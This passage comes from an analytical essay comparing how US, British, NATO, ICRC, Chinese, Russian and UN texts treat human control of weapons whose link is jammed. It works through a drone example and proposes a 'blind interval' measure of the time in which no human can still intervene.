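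One practical objection to requiring continuous control is that jamming would then defeat many attacks on plainly military vehicles. Supporters can answer that fibre-optic cable keeps the human connected despite jamming, and that protecting civilians sometimes means missing a target. Their answer is convincing for a supply road with civilian traffic, but much less so for a tank in an empty field.

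The United States puts more weight on judgement before launch. Its directive can cover a torpedo, a ship's gun and a drone, whose operators have very different amounts of time. A commander can also make a careful decision before launch that later jamming will not undo. Critics reply that a standard flexible enough for every weapon may not rule out any. If a state considers one hurried look at a map "appropriate", others cannot show from that word alone that the state is wrong. The limits on time and area in the 2023 directive partly answer this objection, because an outsider could at least ask what they were.

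Supporters of "meaningful human command" want to preserve responsibility when people cannot follow events in real time. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide. Before deployment, commanders would record what the weapon may do and in which circumstances. This is more demanding than a vague claim of prior judgement because investigators can compare the record with what happened. It also resembles ordinary military practice, since commanders have always given orders to units that may lose contact.

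The comparison with patients and soldiers has limits. A patient's directive concerns the patient's own body, and a doctor at the bedside still has to interpret it. People near a target have not agreed to any directive, and a weapon whose communications are jammed has no one beside it to interpret its instructions. A soldier who finds a school where the order described a barracks can refuse to attack, but software can call off the attack only if someone anticipated the problem and the sensors detect it. An advance directive for a weapon could therefore make it clear whom to blame for a bad attack without giving anyone the power to stop it.

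### Applying the rules to a jammed attack

Suppose a pilot locks a drone on to a military lorry and an enemy jams the link 40 seconds before impact. Fifteen seconds later, a family walks up to the lorry. The pilot chose a lawful target and had a working abort button, but can't call off the strike while the link is jammed.

| Standard | Link required | Treatment of the jammed attack |
|---|---|---|
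| US directive, 2012 and 2023 | None for a target already selected | Allowed, if it stays within the commander's limits |
| British policy | None, if limits set in advance are sufficient | Allowed, if the limits suited the circumstances |
| NATO principles | Some means of deactivating a system that misbehaves | No specific rule |
| ICRC proposals | Enough for timely intervention, if the weapon selects its own targets | Probably outside the proposals |
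| Chinese paper | Enough to suspend the weapon at any time | Not acceptable, but not banned |
| Russian papers | Each state decides | Each state decides |
| UN draft, 2025 version | Depends on the context | Depends on the context |

Only the Chinese paper clearly covers the pilot's loss of control, but it attaches no consequence to it. It also treats 40 seconds without a veto the same as half a second. The American standard for supervised weapons would be more useful, but it does not apply because the drone is semi-autonomous. Factory rules are clearer than any of these texts because they give local control priority and require a remote-controlled mobile machine to stop if it loses its signal.

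A rule could distinguish real from nominal control by measuring the final part of an attack in which the human can no longer respond to anything new. With *D*, *H*, *C* and *M* as in the time test, and *L* as the time from the loss of the link to impact,

blind interval = *D* + *H* + *C* + max(*L*, *M*)

The formula uses the larger of *L* and *M* because an abort command has to arrive before the link fails and early enough for the machine to carry it out. If the link takes 0.1 seconds each way, the pilot takes three seconds to respond and the drone takes one second to abort, the blind interval is 4.2 seconds without jamming. Jamming that starts 40 seconds before impact extends it to 43.2 seconds. If a civilian arrives on the road every 20 minutes on average, the jamming raises the chance that someone arrives too late for the pilot to respond from about 0.35 percent to 3.5 percent.

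A commander who expected the jamming, allowed for 43 seconds and chose a quiet road exercised real control through pre-delegated authority. A commander who approved the attack because the pilot could "always abort" had only nominal control for most of that time. The drone and its flight might be identical in both cases, but the commanders differed in what they knew and planned for. None of these texts requires anyone to express that knowledge and planning as a blind interval.

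Even a rule that did so would be hard to enforce. The drone usually destroys itself on impact, so the best evidence of when contact ended would be at the attacker's ground station. A military could use those records to discipline its commanders, but another country would be unlikely to see them.
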